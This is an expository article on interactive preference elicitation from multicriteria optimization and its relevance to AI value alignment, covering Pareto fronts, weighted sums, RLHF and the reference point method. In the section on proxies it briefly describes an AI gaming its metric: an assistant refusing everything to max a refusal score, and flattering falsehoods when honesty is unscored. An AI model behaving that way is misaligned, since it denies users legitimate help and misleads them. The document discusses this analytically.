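# Interactive preference elicitation from multicriteria optimization and its use in value alignment

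## The problem of choosing between several values at once

Interactive preference elicitation is a family of methods for finding out what a person wants when several of their goals conflict. A computer searches for good compromises, shows the person a few of them, asks a question, and uses the answer to direct the next search. Researchers have developed these methods since the 1970s in multicriteria optimization, a branch of operations research (the mathematical study of planning and management decisions).

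Value alignment is the newer effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in keeping with human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups' values. One person's values can also conflict. Someone may want an AI assistant to be helpful and to avoid harm, but an assistant that helps with every request will sometimes help with a harmful one, and avoiding all risk of harm would mean turning away many people with ordinary questions. Developers therefore need a way to ask people which compromise is acceptable.

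### Objectives and Pareto optimality

An *objective* is a measured quantity that someone wants to maximize or minimize. In value alignment, it is often a score for one human value. In an invented example, a developer has five behaviour policies for an AI assistant, each of which is a rule for how the assistant responds to requests. Testers have scored every policy on helpfulness and harm avoidance, and higher is better on both.

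| Policy | Helpfulness | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 90 | 20 |
| P2 | 70 | 38 |
| P3 | 50 | 50 |
| P4 | 38 | 70 |
| P5 | 20 | 90 |

The *decision maker*, the person whose preferences the developer wants to learn, cannot have the best of both columns. Some policies might still be wasteful, because another attainable option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An option is *Pareto optimal* when no such alternative exists. In symbols, let $f_i(x)$ be the score of option $x$ on objective $i$. Then $x^*$ is Pareto optimal if there is no attainable $x$ with $f_i(x) \ge f_i(x^*)$ for every $i$ and $f_j(x) > f_j(x^*)$ for at least one $j$.

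All five policies pass the test because each step down the table lowers helpfulness and raises harm avoidance, so no policy beats another on both. A sixth policy with scores of (45, 45) would fail because P3 beats it on both, and the developer could drop it without consulting anyone. The test can't determine which of the other five to choose.

The scores of all the Pareto optimal options form the *Pareto front*. Here it has five points. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) surveys engineering problems in which the front usually has infinitely many points. It also warns that the real front may stay unknown if an objective is only an approximation, or if nobody has written down some of the objectives. This warning applies easily to human values. If the testers had forgotten to score honesty, and the discarded (45, 45) policy was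 the most honest of the six, then discarding it was a mistake that nobody could have detected from the two columns.

The *ideal point* combines the best score for each objective on the front, and the *nadir point* combines the worst. In the example, the ideal point is (90, 90), which pairs the helpfulness of P1 with the harm avoidance of P5, and no policy reaches it. The nadir point is (20, 20). From these two points, the decision maker can see that either score can range from 20 to 90 on the front, depending on the other.

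An analyst finds the ideal point by optimizing one objective at a time. The nadir point is harder to find. A common shortcut is to take the worst score on each objective among the options that are best on at least one. With P1 and P5 this correctly gives 20 and 20. With three or more objectives it can go wrong, because the worst score on one objective may belong to an option that is not best on any objective. Miettinen and colleagues call the result a rough estimate and know of no constructive method that computes the nadir point for nonlinear problems.

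### From several scores to one number

Most optimization software can maximize or minimize only one number. A *scalarization* is a formula that turns several objective scores into one. The best known is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harm avoidance, P1 gets 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, P2 gets 60.4, P3 gets 50, P4 gets 47.6 and P5 gets 41, so P1 wins. If the weights are swapped, P5 wins. The weighted sum is easy to explain, but some Pareto optimal options may not rank first under any choice of weights.

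A *value function* is a hypothesis about a person's preferences that gives higher numbers to the options they prefer. Mathematically it looks much like a scalarization, but an analyst picks a scalarization as a tool. For example, a decision maker who cares mostly about whichever value scores lower might have a value function equal to the lower of the two scores plus a tenth of their sum. P3 then gets 50 + 10 = 60, P2 and P4 get 48.8 each, and P1 and P5 get 31, so this person prefers P3. Because this function rises whenever either score rises, the option that maximizes it is always Pareto optimal.

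If the analyst knew the decision maker's value function, there would be nothing left to ask. But value functions are seldom known explicitly, as Miettinen and colleagues point out, and they serve mainly as theoretical background. Zionts and Wallenius (1976) based the method in *An interactive programming method for solving the multiple criteria problem* on the assumption that the decision maker has a utility function (another name for a value function) but cannot state it.

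Other researchers do without a value function and treat choice as *satisficing*, in which a person has certain levels to reach and is content with any option that reaches them. Someone who insists on at least 35 for each value would be satisfied with P2, P3 or P4. On this view, questions help a person find out which levels are reasonable to insist on, rather than measure a value function that the person already has.

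### Before, after or during the search

Whichever picture is right, the decision maker has to state preferences at some point, and researchers classify methods by when this happens. *An Overview of Techniques for Solving Multiobjective Mathematical Programs*, a survey in *Management Science*, weighed the advantages of stating preferences before, during and after the optimization. Miettinen and colleagues add the case in which nobody states any. The computer then returns a neutral compromise, which for the five policies would probably be P3.

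In *a priori* methods, the decision maker supplies weights, targets or a whole value function before the search, and the computer returns the option that fits them best. This takes only one search but demands a great deal of the person. Geiger (2008), in *Proposition of the Interactive Pareto Iterated Local Search Procedure*, notes that such methods need comparatively rich preference information, enough to reduce the whole problem to one objective. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011) attributes the difficulty to people having to define their preferences before they have seen any attainable option. For example, a decision maker might ask for 80 on both values, which none of the five policies comes near, or cautiously ask for 30 on both and perhaps end up with less than was available.

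In *a posteriori* methods, the computer first works out a representative set of Pareto optimal options, and the decision maker then picks one. Nobody has to discuss values in the abstract, and, as Geiger notes, the decision maker can do other work while the computer runs. The drawbacks are that the computer spends time on options no one will want and that the decision maker must then compare the results. Comparing five options scored on two values is easy, but comparing several hundred policies scored on eight values is hard.

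*Interactive* methods collect the decision maker's preferences during the search, which operations researchers also call the *progressive articulation of preferences*. Miettinen and colleagues describe the usual loop. The computer shows the ideal and nadir points and one Pareto optimal starting option. The decision maker gives some preference information, the computer generates one or more new options to match, and the decision maker can keep the best option so far. This repeats until the decision maker wants to stop.

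A session with the five policies might go like this. The decision maker learns that both scores range from 20 to 90, sees P3 first, and asks for more harm avoidance. The computer offers P4, which raises harm avoidance by 20 points and lowers helpfulness by 12, and they accept. They ask for still more harm avoidance. P5 would raise it by another 20 points but lower helpfulness by 18, to 20, so they decline, return to P4 and stop without having seen P1 or P2. If the same person had said beforehand that harm avoidance comes first, an a priori method could well have selected P5.

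Researchers claim this kind of learning as the main advantage of interactive methods. People discover what is attainable and what they must give up to get it, and may change their minds about what they want. Miettinen and colleagues distinguish a learning phase, in which the decision maker explores, from a decision phase, in which they settle on an option within the region they have come to like. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, add that preferences stated this way are local. How much helpfulness a person will give up for harm avoidance depends on how much of each they currently have. A question asked at P4 can account for those amounts, unlike a global weight.

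Interactive methods still make demands on the decision maker, who, as Geiger points out, has to be present while the search runs. The decision maker's answers may also be unreliable. The PAINT paper treats any preference information as partial and perhaps flawed, which is one reason to let people revise it. Afsar and colleagues report that real applications end after surprisingly few rounds. One explanation they cite is that people feel a loss on one objective more keenly than an equal gain on another, so every move along the front is unpleasant. A decision maker may stop early because they are satisfied with the solution or because they no longer want to continue.

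### Why progressive questioning arose in the 1970s

The interactive approach grew out of dissatisfaction with what older methods required of their users. Nijkamp and Spronk (1979), in *Analysis of Production and Location Decisions by Means of Multi-Criteria Analysis*, complained that nearly all traditional techniques made planners translate every consideration into a common denominator such as income or profit. Goal programming, which dates from the 1950s, removed that requirement by letting a manager set a target for each goal and then minimizing the shortfalls. But the manager had to decide in advance on the targets, the priority class of each goal and the weights within each class. Nijkamp and Spronk thought highly of the technique but considered this need for detailed prior information an important drawback.

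In *Linear programming with multiple objective functions* (1971), Benayoun, de Montgolfier and colleagues presented the "step method", or STEM, as an alternative to combining objectives in a weighted sum whose weights are fixed beforehand. STEM alternates between computation and decision phases. Over a few rounds, the decision maker learns to recognize good solutions and to judge how much each objective matters. In 1972 Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg published *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization*, which they illustrated with the running of an academic department. Time-sharing computers made this kind of dialogue practical because a person could type an answer and wait for the next result.

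Zionts and Wallenius met in Brussels in 1973, according to Steuer and Zionts's *Short MCDM History* (MCDM stands for multiple criteria decision making). Three years later they published their own method, which relies on yes-or-no answers. *MCDM Developments in the 1970s* (Köksalan, Wallenius and Zionts, 2011) lists these three methods among the important ones of the decade. By 1979 the researchers involved had held conferences in France and the United States and founded a special interest group.

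These methods required little information from the decision maker at a time, as Nijkamp and Spronk's procedure illustrates. The computer starts with the worst possible outcome on every goal, and the decision maker chooses which goal to improve first. The computer then calculates how far that improvement would reduce what remains possible on the other goals, and the decision maker judges whether the sacrifice is justified. If it isn't, the computer tries a smaller improvement.

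In one hypothetical example, a brick factory makes two varieties of brick. Its managers cannot write down a profit function because the market is uncertain and a new machine keeps causing problems. The session starts from 2 million bricks of one variety and 8 million of the other. The managers accept some increases, reject one as too costly, and finish at 5 million and 8.25 million without assigning a weight to anything.

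### How developers collect preferences for AI systems

AI developers also found that people cannot write down what they want, but responded differently. Their main technique is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then ask annotators to compare pairs of models' answers, and fit a *reward model* that gives each answer a single score in line with those choices. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

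In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) stresses that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. This later training now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF and related methods still dominate the part that deals with human preferences.

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. It takes much less effort to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. They also fit neatly into a statistical model of choice. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it gives the probability of the choice as

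$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the unobserved reward. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the better answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 to about 88 per cent. Developers look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, to logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences count. Adding 100 to every reward leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a score on its own has no absolute meaning.

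A single comparison shows only which of two answers a person picked. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources, and the user preferred that answer. The user may have known the right name, or liked the caution or the fuller reply, but the data don't record the reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the ways such choices can mislead: an annotator may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong.

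The same gap appears when values compete. Suppose an annotator could compare whole policies and chose P4 over P3. Even if we generously assume that the annotator ranks policies by a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, the choice implies only that the weight on harm avoidance is above 0.375. In ordinary RLHF the developer learns even less, because annotators judge single answers and nobody scores each one for helpfulness and harm.

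Pairwise comparisons also don't record strength of preference. The Bradley–Terry model estimates something like it from how often people choose each answer, but the same frequency can have different causes. If 73 of 100 people choose answer A, its fitted lead is about 1, whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 73 people strongly prefer A and 27 just as strongly prefer the other answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) is one attempt to learn preference strength itself and feed it into the reward model.

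A single score can also hide disagreement between annotators. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) explains that developers normally pool all the annotators' choices, so the trained model reflects the preferences of that population. If half of the annotators always put helpfulness first and the other half always put harm avoidance first, their pooled choices between a more helpful response and a less harmful one split evenly. The reward model then gives both responses the same score, even though every annotator had a firm preference between them.

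In multicriteria optimization terms, RLHF is closest to the a priori methods, because the developer collects preferences first, builds one function from them, and then optimizes it. Annotators are better placed than a planner who has to set weights without seeing any outcomes, because they react to actual answers. But they don't see how much their choices will worsen the trained model on some other value. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) observes that standard RLHF treats the comparison data as fixed, and proposes choosing which answers to compare based on where the reward model is still uncertain. This makes the questioning adaptive and reduces the annotation needed, but it doesn't let annotators look at a compromise and reconsider their preferences.

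### How far the two fields have met

Very little published work applies an established interactive method such as STEM to the values of an AI system. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers on value alignment and found six themes, including the difficulty of expressing priorities and how values change over time. None of the six is multicriteria optimization. Their search covered computer science papers up to November 2023, so it could have missed work in operations research journals or more recent papers, but it would probably have shown a connection between the two fields if researchers often combined them.

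Value alignment research has adopted the vocabulary of multicriteria optimization more than its methods. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) starts from the observation that combining several objectives into a single reward may limit how much of the Pareto front a learning system explores. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps multiple objectives while learning from preferences. Interactive optimization has begun to borrow from language model research too, as in *ParetoChat* (2026), which puts a language model between the decision maker and the optimizer.

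Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, are unusual in directly addressing when to elicit preferences. When they rewarded a simulated traffic light controller only for minimizing stops, it did so by keeping one road permanently at red. They wanted drivers to be able to shift the controller's priorities. Fixing preferences in advance ruled that out, and preferences learned during training might not keep up with a large change. They therefore elicited preferences a posteriori, training a separate model for each objective and letting approaching drivers vote every five seconds on how much weight each model should get. The resulting controller did better overall on speeds, stops and waits. They use "during" to mean that a machine learns the preferences while it trains. Their options do not include questioning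 a person who learns as the search goes on, which is what operations researchers have meant by "during" since STEM.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes the closest approach so far, which learned people's utility functions from about 40 pairwise comparisons each. People compared the overall outcomes of allocating donated hearts, rather than individual allocation decisions as in most earlier practice. The researchers then searched for an allocation policy that scored well on the elicited function. The questions are few and explicit, and they concern the ends that people care about, as a decision analyst would want. However, they are still asked before the search for a policy, not during it.

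## Choosing the values to ask about and giving them scales

Before a developer can ask anyone about compromises between values, someone has to choose the values and decide how to score them. In the example, testers had already chosen helpfulness and harm avoidance and scored five policies on both. Interactive methods start from a table of such scores, so a decision maker can ask for more of a value only if the table includes it.

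### Separating ends from means

Decision analysts try to list the objectives before they look at the options. Ralph Keeney calls this *value-focused thinking*. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he argues that the usual practice of starting with the options is backward, because options matter only as means to achieve values.

An analyst can list everything the decision maker hopes to achieve and ask why each item matters. Suppose the list contains helpfulness, harm avoidance and a high rate of refusing suspicious requests. Refusals matter to the decision maker because they prevent harm, so a high refusal rate is a *means objective*. Preventing harm matters for its own sake in this decision, so harm avoidance is an *ends objective*. Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* explains that the same objective can change roles when the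 decision changes. For an engineer who is only choosing a filter for suspicious requests, a high refusal rate might reasonably be the ends objective.

Means objectives are risky to optimize because there is often another way to reach the end. For example, a policy that answers the safe part of a suspicious request and leaves out the dangerous part could prevent as much harm as one that refuses, but a developer who scored refusals would rate it lower. The heart transplant study avoided this problem by asking people about the outcomes of allocation.

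People also leave out objectives they care about. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people deciding on their own often miss up to half of the objectives they later call important. In one of the group's experiments, MBA students choosing an internship listed about six objectives on average, then recognized about 20 on a master list as relevant to them. The objectives they had missed mattered to them about as much as the ones they had listed. Students who accepted a challenge to add nine more listed about 12 in total. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite evidence that companies, too, often use too few criteria when they evaluate strategic options.

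### Testing the list

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual from 2009, sets out several checks for a draft list, which typically has between six and twenty objectives.

*Completeness* means that the list includes every objective that matters for comparing the options. The two-column table is incomplete if honesty matters, and relying on it could have led the developer to discard the most honest policy. The manual recommends looking first for missing categories and then for gaps within each category.

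*Redundancy* means that the list contains objectives it doesn't need. If none of the five policies reveals a private address, a privacy column won't affect the choice. The manual advises caution before dropping such a column, because a policy proposed later may score differently.

Double counting is a more damaging kind of redundancy. Suppose the developer adds a refusals column whose scores equal the harm avoidance scores. P1 and P5 tie at 55 when helpfulness and harm avoidance have equal weights, but with equal weights on all three columns, P5 gets 66.7 and P1 gets 43.3. The extra column has given harm avoidance two thirds of the total weight without anyone deciding that it should have that much.

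Two columns can rise and fall together without counting the same thing twice. In the manual's example, a drug company scores new compounds on both commercial value and unmet medical need. To check for double counting, the company imagines two compounds that differ only in how much medical need they meet. If it still prefers the one that meets more, it values meeting medical need apart from the money. The developer could likewise imagine two policies with equal helpfulness and harm avoidance but different refusal rates. If the decision maker prefers the policy that refuses less, that preference probably reflects an unlisted value, such as respect for users, which the developer should score instead of refusal rate.

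*Preferential independence* concerns how objectives interact. An objective is preferentially independent of the others if a person can rank scores on it without knowing the other scores. In symbols, take any two scores $a$ and $b$ on the objective, and any two sets of scores $c$ and $c'$ on the rest. Then

$$(a,c) \succeq (b,c) \iff (a,c') \succeq (b,c')$$

where $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". The manual's example of a failure is a trifle, which people enjoy for the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, and not just the amount of each.

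A list with columns for accuracy and detail fails too. More detail improves an assistant's answers when they are accurate, but makes them more convincing and therefore worse when they are mostly false. No weighted sum can represent this preference, because the weight on detail would have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second. The developer could merge the two columns into one for correct information, or reject every policy below a minimum accuracy, above which more detail is always better. The manual recommends trying both kinds of repair before using a more complicated formula.

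### Giving each objective a scale

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say a scale should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A scale is operational if someone can collect the data for it. An assistant's refusal rate is easy to collect and understand, but it isn't direct, because it measures how the assistant responds to requests, not harm. It also isn't comprehensive, because an assistant can also do harm by answering a request that looks innocent.

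Analysts conventionally convert each measurement into a score from 0 to 100 on an *interval scale*, where equal differences represent equal changes in value. In one of the manual's examples, 200 new jobs score 0 and 1,000 score 100, so 600 score 50 if the relationship is linear. Some relationships are curved. For example, extra office space adds less value once an office reaches about 250 square metres.

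For the five policies, an interval scale means that the step from 50 to 70 on harm avoidance (P3 to P4) is worth as much as the step from 70 to 90 (P4 to P5). The two steps might not be worth the same if the testers had only counted harmful answers, because the last few a stricter policy prevents could be the most dangerous. An interval scale also has no meaningful zero, so a score of 80 isn't five times as good as a score of 16.

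### The meaning of a value and its importance

An analyst knows what to count for "new jobs" but not for "harm avoidance". McKinlay and colleagues found that AI guidelines often describe values vaguely, which leaves developers to interpret them, perhaps inconsistently. The *grounding* of a value is the rule for judging how well a given behaviour serves it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes grounding values in a specific domain as a step that researchers often overlook, although computers can't use values without it. A person's *value system* is the relative importance they give to the named values.

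People can share a grounding but have different value systems. Suppose Ruth and Omar both accept the testers' scores, but Ruth puts a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harm avoidance, and Omar does the reverse. P1 then does best on Ruth's weighted sum, and P5 does best on Omar's.

Ines has the same weights as Omar, but she also counts it as harm when a policy refuses someone who needs urgent medical advice, as P5 often does. On her scale, P5 scores 50 for harm avoidance instead of 90, while the other policies keep their scores. P5's total falls from 69 to 41, so she chooses P4, which gets 60.4.

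A developer who assumed that Ines shared the testers' grounding would misread her choice. On the testers' scores, preferring P4 to P5 implies a weight of more than 0.526 on helpfulness, but her weight is 0.3. The developer would conclude that she cares less about harm than she does, because her idea of harm is broader than the testers'.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Decision analysts normally ask people about their values. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that direct questions often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match what people do in real life. They propose *value inference*, which starts from people's actions and the reasons they give for them. It has three steps:

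- *Identification* finds the values that are relevant in a particular context.
- *Estimation* works out how each person prioritizes those values.
- *Aggregation* combines the individual value systems into one or more for the whole group.

Context affects how people rank values. Someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. General lists of human values are also not specific enough for most practical decisions.

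Liscio and colleagues think that estimating people's values takes more than observing their behaviour, because people's priorities are often implicit even to themselves. In their example, policy makers consult the public online about COVID-19 rules, and a computer estimates a value system for a participant called Amber that differs noticeably from society's. The list of values may lack one that she cares about, or the computer may have misinterpreted her behaviour. Amber may also disagree that she differs from everyone else, in which case the aggregation of participants' values needs to be rechecked. A software agent helps her find the cause by asking concrete questions, such as why she voted for a particular proposal. This resembles an interactive optimization session, except that Amber reacts to an estimate of her values rather than to a new option.

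None of the three steps is devoted to grounding, so the mistake about Ines could easily pass for a mistake in estimation.

### Learning groundings and value systems separately

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that identification has already produced a list of values $v_1, \dots, v_m$. Each value has an alignment function $A_{v_i}$, which scores how well an option $e$ serves it, and together these functions form the grounding. Person $j$ then ranks the options by

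$$f_j\big(A_{v_1}(e), \dots, A_{v_m}(e)\big)$$

where $f_j$ reflects how important each value is to that person. In the experiments, $f_j$ is always a weighted sum.

The running example is a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Higher scores are better. If efficiency counts double, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the driver takes the highway even though it is slower and efficiency is the more important value.

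The researchers warn that such results depend on the units. Recording the same travel times in units half as long would double the efficiency scores to −3.6 and −4.2. With unchanged weights, the totals would be −9.2 and −9.6, and the city route would win. People therefore can't interpret a statement like "efficiency is twice as important" until they know the scales.

A neural network learns the grounding from experts, who compare two *trajectories*, or sequences of situations and actions, on one value at a time. For each comparison, an expert gives a number $y$ between 0 and 1 that measures how much better the first trajectory serves the value than the second. This number follows the Bradley–Terry formula with alignment scores in place of rewards, but it is not the probability of a choice. The network learns alignment scores that reproduce the experts' numbers.

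The size of each difference matters because the method later adds the scores together. An expert who says only that one route is more sustainable doesn't indicate how much lost time that could outweigh. The researchers prove that if the network fits the data as well as possible, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, its scores for them all differ from the true ones by the same constant. Experts who can't give precise values of $y$ could rate each trajectory on a simple scale, and the researchers would calculate $y$ from the ratings.

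To learn the weights, the researchers use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. The method starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often this agent and the observed one take each action in each situation, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. They did not rely on this technique for the grounding, because behaviour mainly shows a person's favourite. If someone always picks $a$ over $b$ and $c$, their choices don't show whether they prefer $b$ to $c$.

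Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated agents whose real groundings and weights they knew. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible). Evacuating people during an intense fire serves proximity but can conflict with professionalism, because it endangers the firefighter. After training on 10,000 pairs of trajectories, the learned grounding gave the right preference for over 98 per cent of test pairs, whichever weights the researchers applied. The estimated weights were almost exact, such as 0.401 and 0.601 for an agent whose real weights were 0.4 and 0.6.

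In Roadworld, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The researchers measured sustainability by fuel use and efficiency by travel time. The method reproduced the drivers' behaviour perfectly but sometimes got their weights wrong. For one driver, whose weights were 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, it estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Faster roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The estimate still predicted 95 per cent of the driver's preferences between random pairs of trajectories.

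That is good enough to predict driving in this part of Shanghai. But the weights don't describe what the driver cares about, and they might predict badly in a city where fast roads use more fuel. Asking the driver directly about a slow route that saves fuel would separate the two values, whereas ordinary driving rarely presents that choice.

Learning from real people would also be harder. The simulated experts' answers came from known formulas, and the researchers had direct access to each agent's policy instead of having to estimate it from a limited number of demonstrations. They have tried a similar framework on real data, but only for single decisions rather than sequences.

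The weighted sum is another restriction, because it cannot represent some preferences. The decision maker in the first section who cared mostly about the lower of the two scores chose P3, which always gets 50 when the weights add up to 1. With any such weights, either P1 or P5 gets at least 55, so no estimate of the weights could describe this person correctly. The method also assumes that everyone shares a grounding, but some people may understand fairness as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of work. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* allows groups in a society to have different value systems.

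### When a score misses the value

A poor proxy can do more damage in a computer search than in a discussion, because the computer will find any options that score well, regardless of how they achieve the score. For example, the traffic light controller minimized stops by keeping one road at red. Similarly, an assistant scored on refusals could get full marks by refusing everything. The decision maker would probably notice this in a sample of the assistant's answers but not in a table of scores.

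If a value is left out, the computer can sacrifice it without penalty. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney gives the example of air pollution standards, which people have usually judged by parts per million of various pollutants. Asking the people affected would bring up health, visibility and jobs. Similarly, without an honesty score, a search will favour flattering falsehoods whenever testers find them helpful. If a decision maker keeps rejecting options with good scores, that may be a sign that a value is missing. The analyst should ask why, since people's sense of which objectives are relevant can change during a session.

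Some values are hard to measure. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021) describes values as tacit, subjective, and hard to understand outside their social and cultural context. Dignity, for example, has no unit of measurement, but an expert can still rate each policy's respect for it from 0 to 100. The manual suggests giving raters examples with recommended scores to keep them consistent, and choosing raters who have no stake in the result.

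Even so, two careful raters might give P4 different scores for dignity, such as 40 and 70. The disagreement doesn't matter if P4 remains the best choice with either score. Otherwise, the developer could leave dignity out of the calculation and ask the decision maker to consider it directly when comparing the last few policies.

### Values that people will not trade

Some people object to putting values on a common scale because they consider the values *incommensurable*. Suppose a decision maker can't say whether P2 or P4 is better. If the two were equally good, adding one point of helpfulness to P4 should make it the better policy. But the decision maker may still be unable to choose, in which case neither original policy was better and they weren't equally good. No value function can represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

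Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* offers people help in examining their feelings and making trade-offs between incommensurable objectives. This may be useful to someone who finds the comparison difficult, but it doesn't address the objection that there is no correct trade-off to find. Interactive methods can partly avoid this disagreement. The test for Pareto optimality compares policies on helpfulness and harm avoidance separately, so the developer can still discard any policy that another beats on one value and at least matches on the other. The decision maker can then pick one of the remaining policies without claiming that it is the best.

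Prohibitions raise a different difficulty. Someone may believe that an assistant must never help build a weapon, however useful it is otherwise, but in a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can make up for any loss on harm avoidance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent ethical imperatives, because it judges options only by how far they promote each value.

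A developer can treat a prohibition as a *constraint* and reject any policy that breaks it before comparing the rest. If the minimum for harm avoidance is 40, the developer rejects P1 and P2, however helpful they are. But a trained model may still break a rule occasionally, so the developer has to decide how often is tolerable. That decision is again a trade-off, because reducing violations from one in 10,000 conversations to one in a million would probably mean refusing more ordinary requests.

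Another approach is a *lexicographic order*, which ranks the values and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. If harm avoidance comes first, this order ranks P5 highest. It would also rank P5 above a policy with 89 for harm avoidance and 90 for helpfulness, though most people would surely prefer that policy. Exact ties are rare on a finely graded scale, so the lower-ranked values hardly ever affect the choice.

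*Reservation levels* are the lowest scores that a person would accept. They work like constraints, except that the person can change them after learning what is available. If a decision maker insists on at least 60 for both values, no policy qualifies. If they lower both levels to 45, P3 qualifies, and they never have to say how much helpfulness a point of harm avoidance is worth. Reservation levels suit values that people are reluctant to trade, but not true prohibitions, which shouldn't be relaxed just because keeping them means giving up a lot on other values.

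## Asking for target levels with the reference point method

Besides a reservation level, a decision maker can have an *aspiration level* for an objective, the score they want on it. A list of aspiration levels, one for each objective, is a *reference point*. In the *reference point method*, the decision maker names a reference point, the computer finds a Pareto optimal option to fit it, and the decision maker looks at the result and revises the reference point.

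Andrzej Wierzbicki developed the reference point method at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* (Wierzbicki, 1979) showed that any reference point, attainable or not, can be used instead of a set of weights. Wierzbicki wanted a practical method, suspecting that senior decision makers would lose patience with a long series of questions about which alternative they prefer and doubting that people think in weights at all. For example, someone shopping for milk, bread and a shirt for their son has goals in mind, and may buy a toy as well if they have enough money.

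### A session with the five policies

Suppose the decision maker has learned that both scores range from 20 to 90 and asks for 60 on helpfulness and 45 on harm avoidance, or (60, 45) for short. No policy reaches both targets, so the computer needs a rule for choosing the policy that comes closest.

The simplest rule is *max-min*. For each policy, the computer subtracts the target from the score on each objective and keeps the lower of the two differences. It then picks the policy with the highest number. P2 is 10 points above the helpfulness target but 7 below the harm avoidance target, so it gets −7. P3 is 10 below the helpfulness target and 5 above the harm avoidance target, so it gets −10. The table gives the results for this reference point and two others.

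| Policy | (60, 45) | (55, 50) | (45, 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | −25 | −30 | −25 |
| P2 | **−7** | −12 | −7 |
| P3 | −10 | **−5** | **5** |
| P4 | −22 | −17 | −7 |
| P5 | −40 | −35 | −25 |

P2 scores best in the first round. The analyst then asks, roughly in Wierzbicki's words, whether the decision maker accepts this as the best available result for the levels they requested or would like to change those levels. The decision maker sees that P2 is more helpful than they requested but less careful, and changes the reference point to (55, 50). The computer now returns P3.

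Someone with more modest targets might have started with (45, 45). P3 wins again, exceeding both targets by 5 points. The sign of the winning number is useful feedback, because a negative number means that no policy meets all the targets and a positive one means that at least one policy exceeds them all.

### Options that a weighted sum cannot find

The decision maker could not have reached P2 or P3 by adjusting the weights in a weighted sum. For example, using P1 for five conversations in every seven and P5 for the other two would give average scores of (70, 40), which is as helpful as P2 and 2 points better on harm avoidance. With any positive weights, this mixture therefore has a higher weighted sum than P2. The mixture's weighted sum is an average of those of P1 and P5, so at least one of them must also have a higher weighted sum than P2. If one of the weights is zero, either P1 or P5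 alone has the highest weighted sum.

Reversing the proportions gives (40, 70), which rules out P4, and an equal mixture gives (55, 55), which rules out P3. All three policies are *unsupported options*, meaning that they are Pareto optimal but no weighted sum ranks them first. On a graph of the two scores, they lie below the straight line from P1 to P5.

A developer who raised the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 would see P5 win until the weight reached 0.5, and P1 win after that. They might conclude that the assistant must be either very cautious or very permissive, although the table contains three compromises.

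The developer could also use the mixture, since it has better average scores than P2. But then chance would decide whether a user got the permissive assistant or the cautious one, and most users would probably object. If nobody did, there would be little reason to look for unsupported options.

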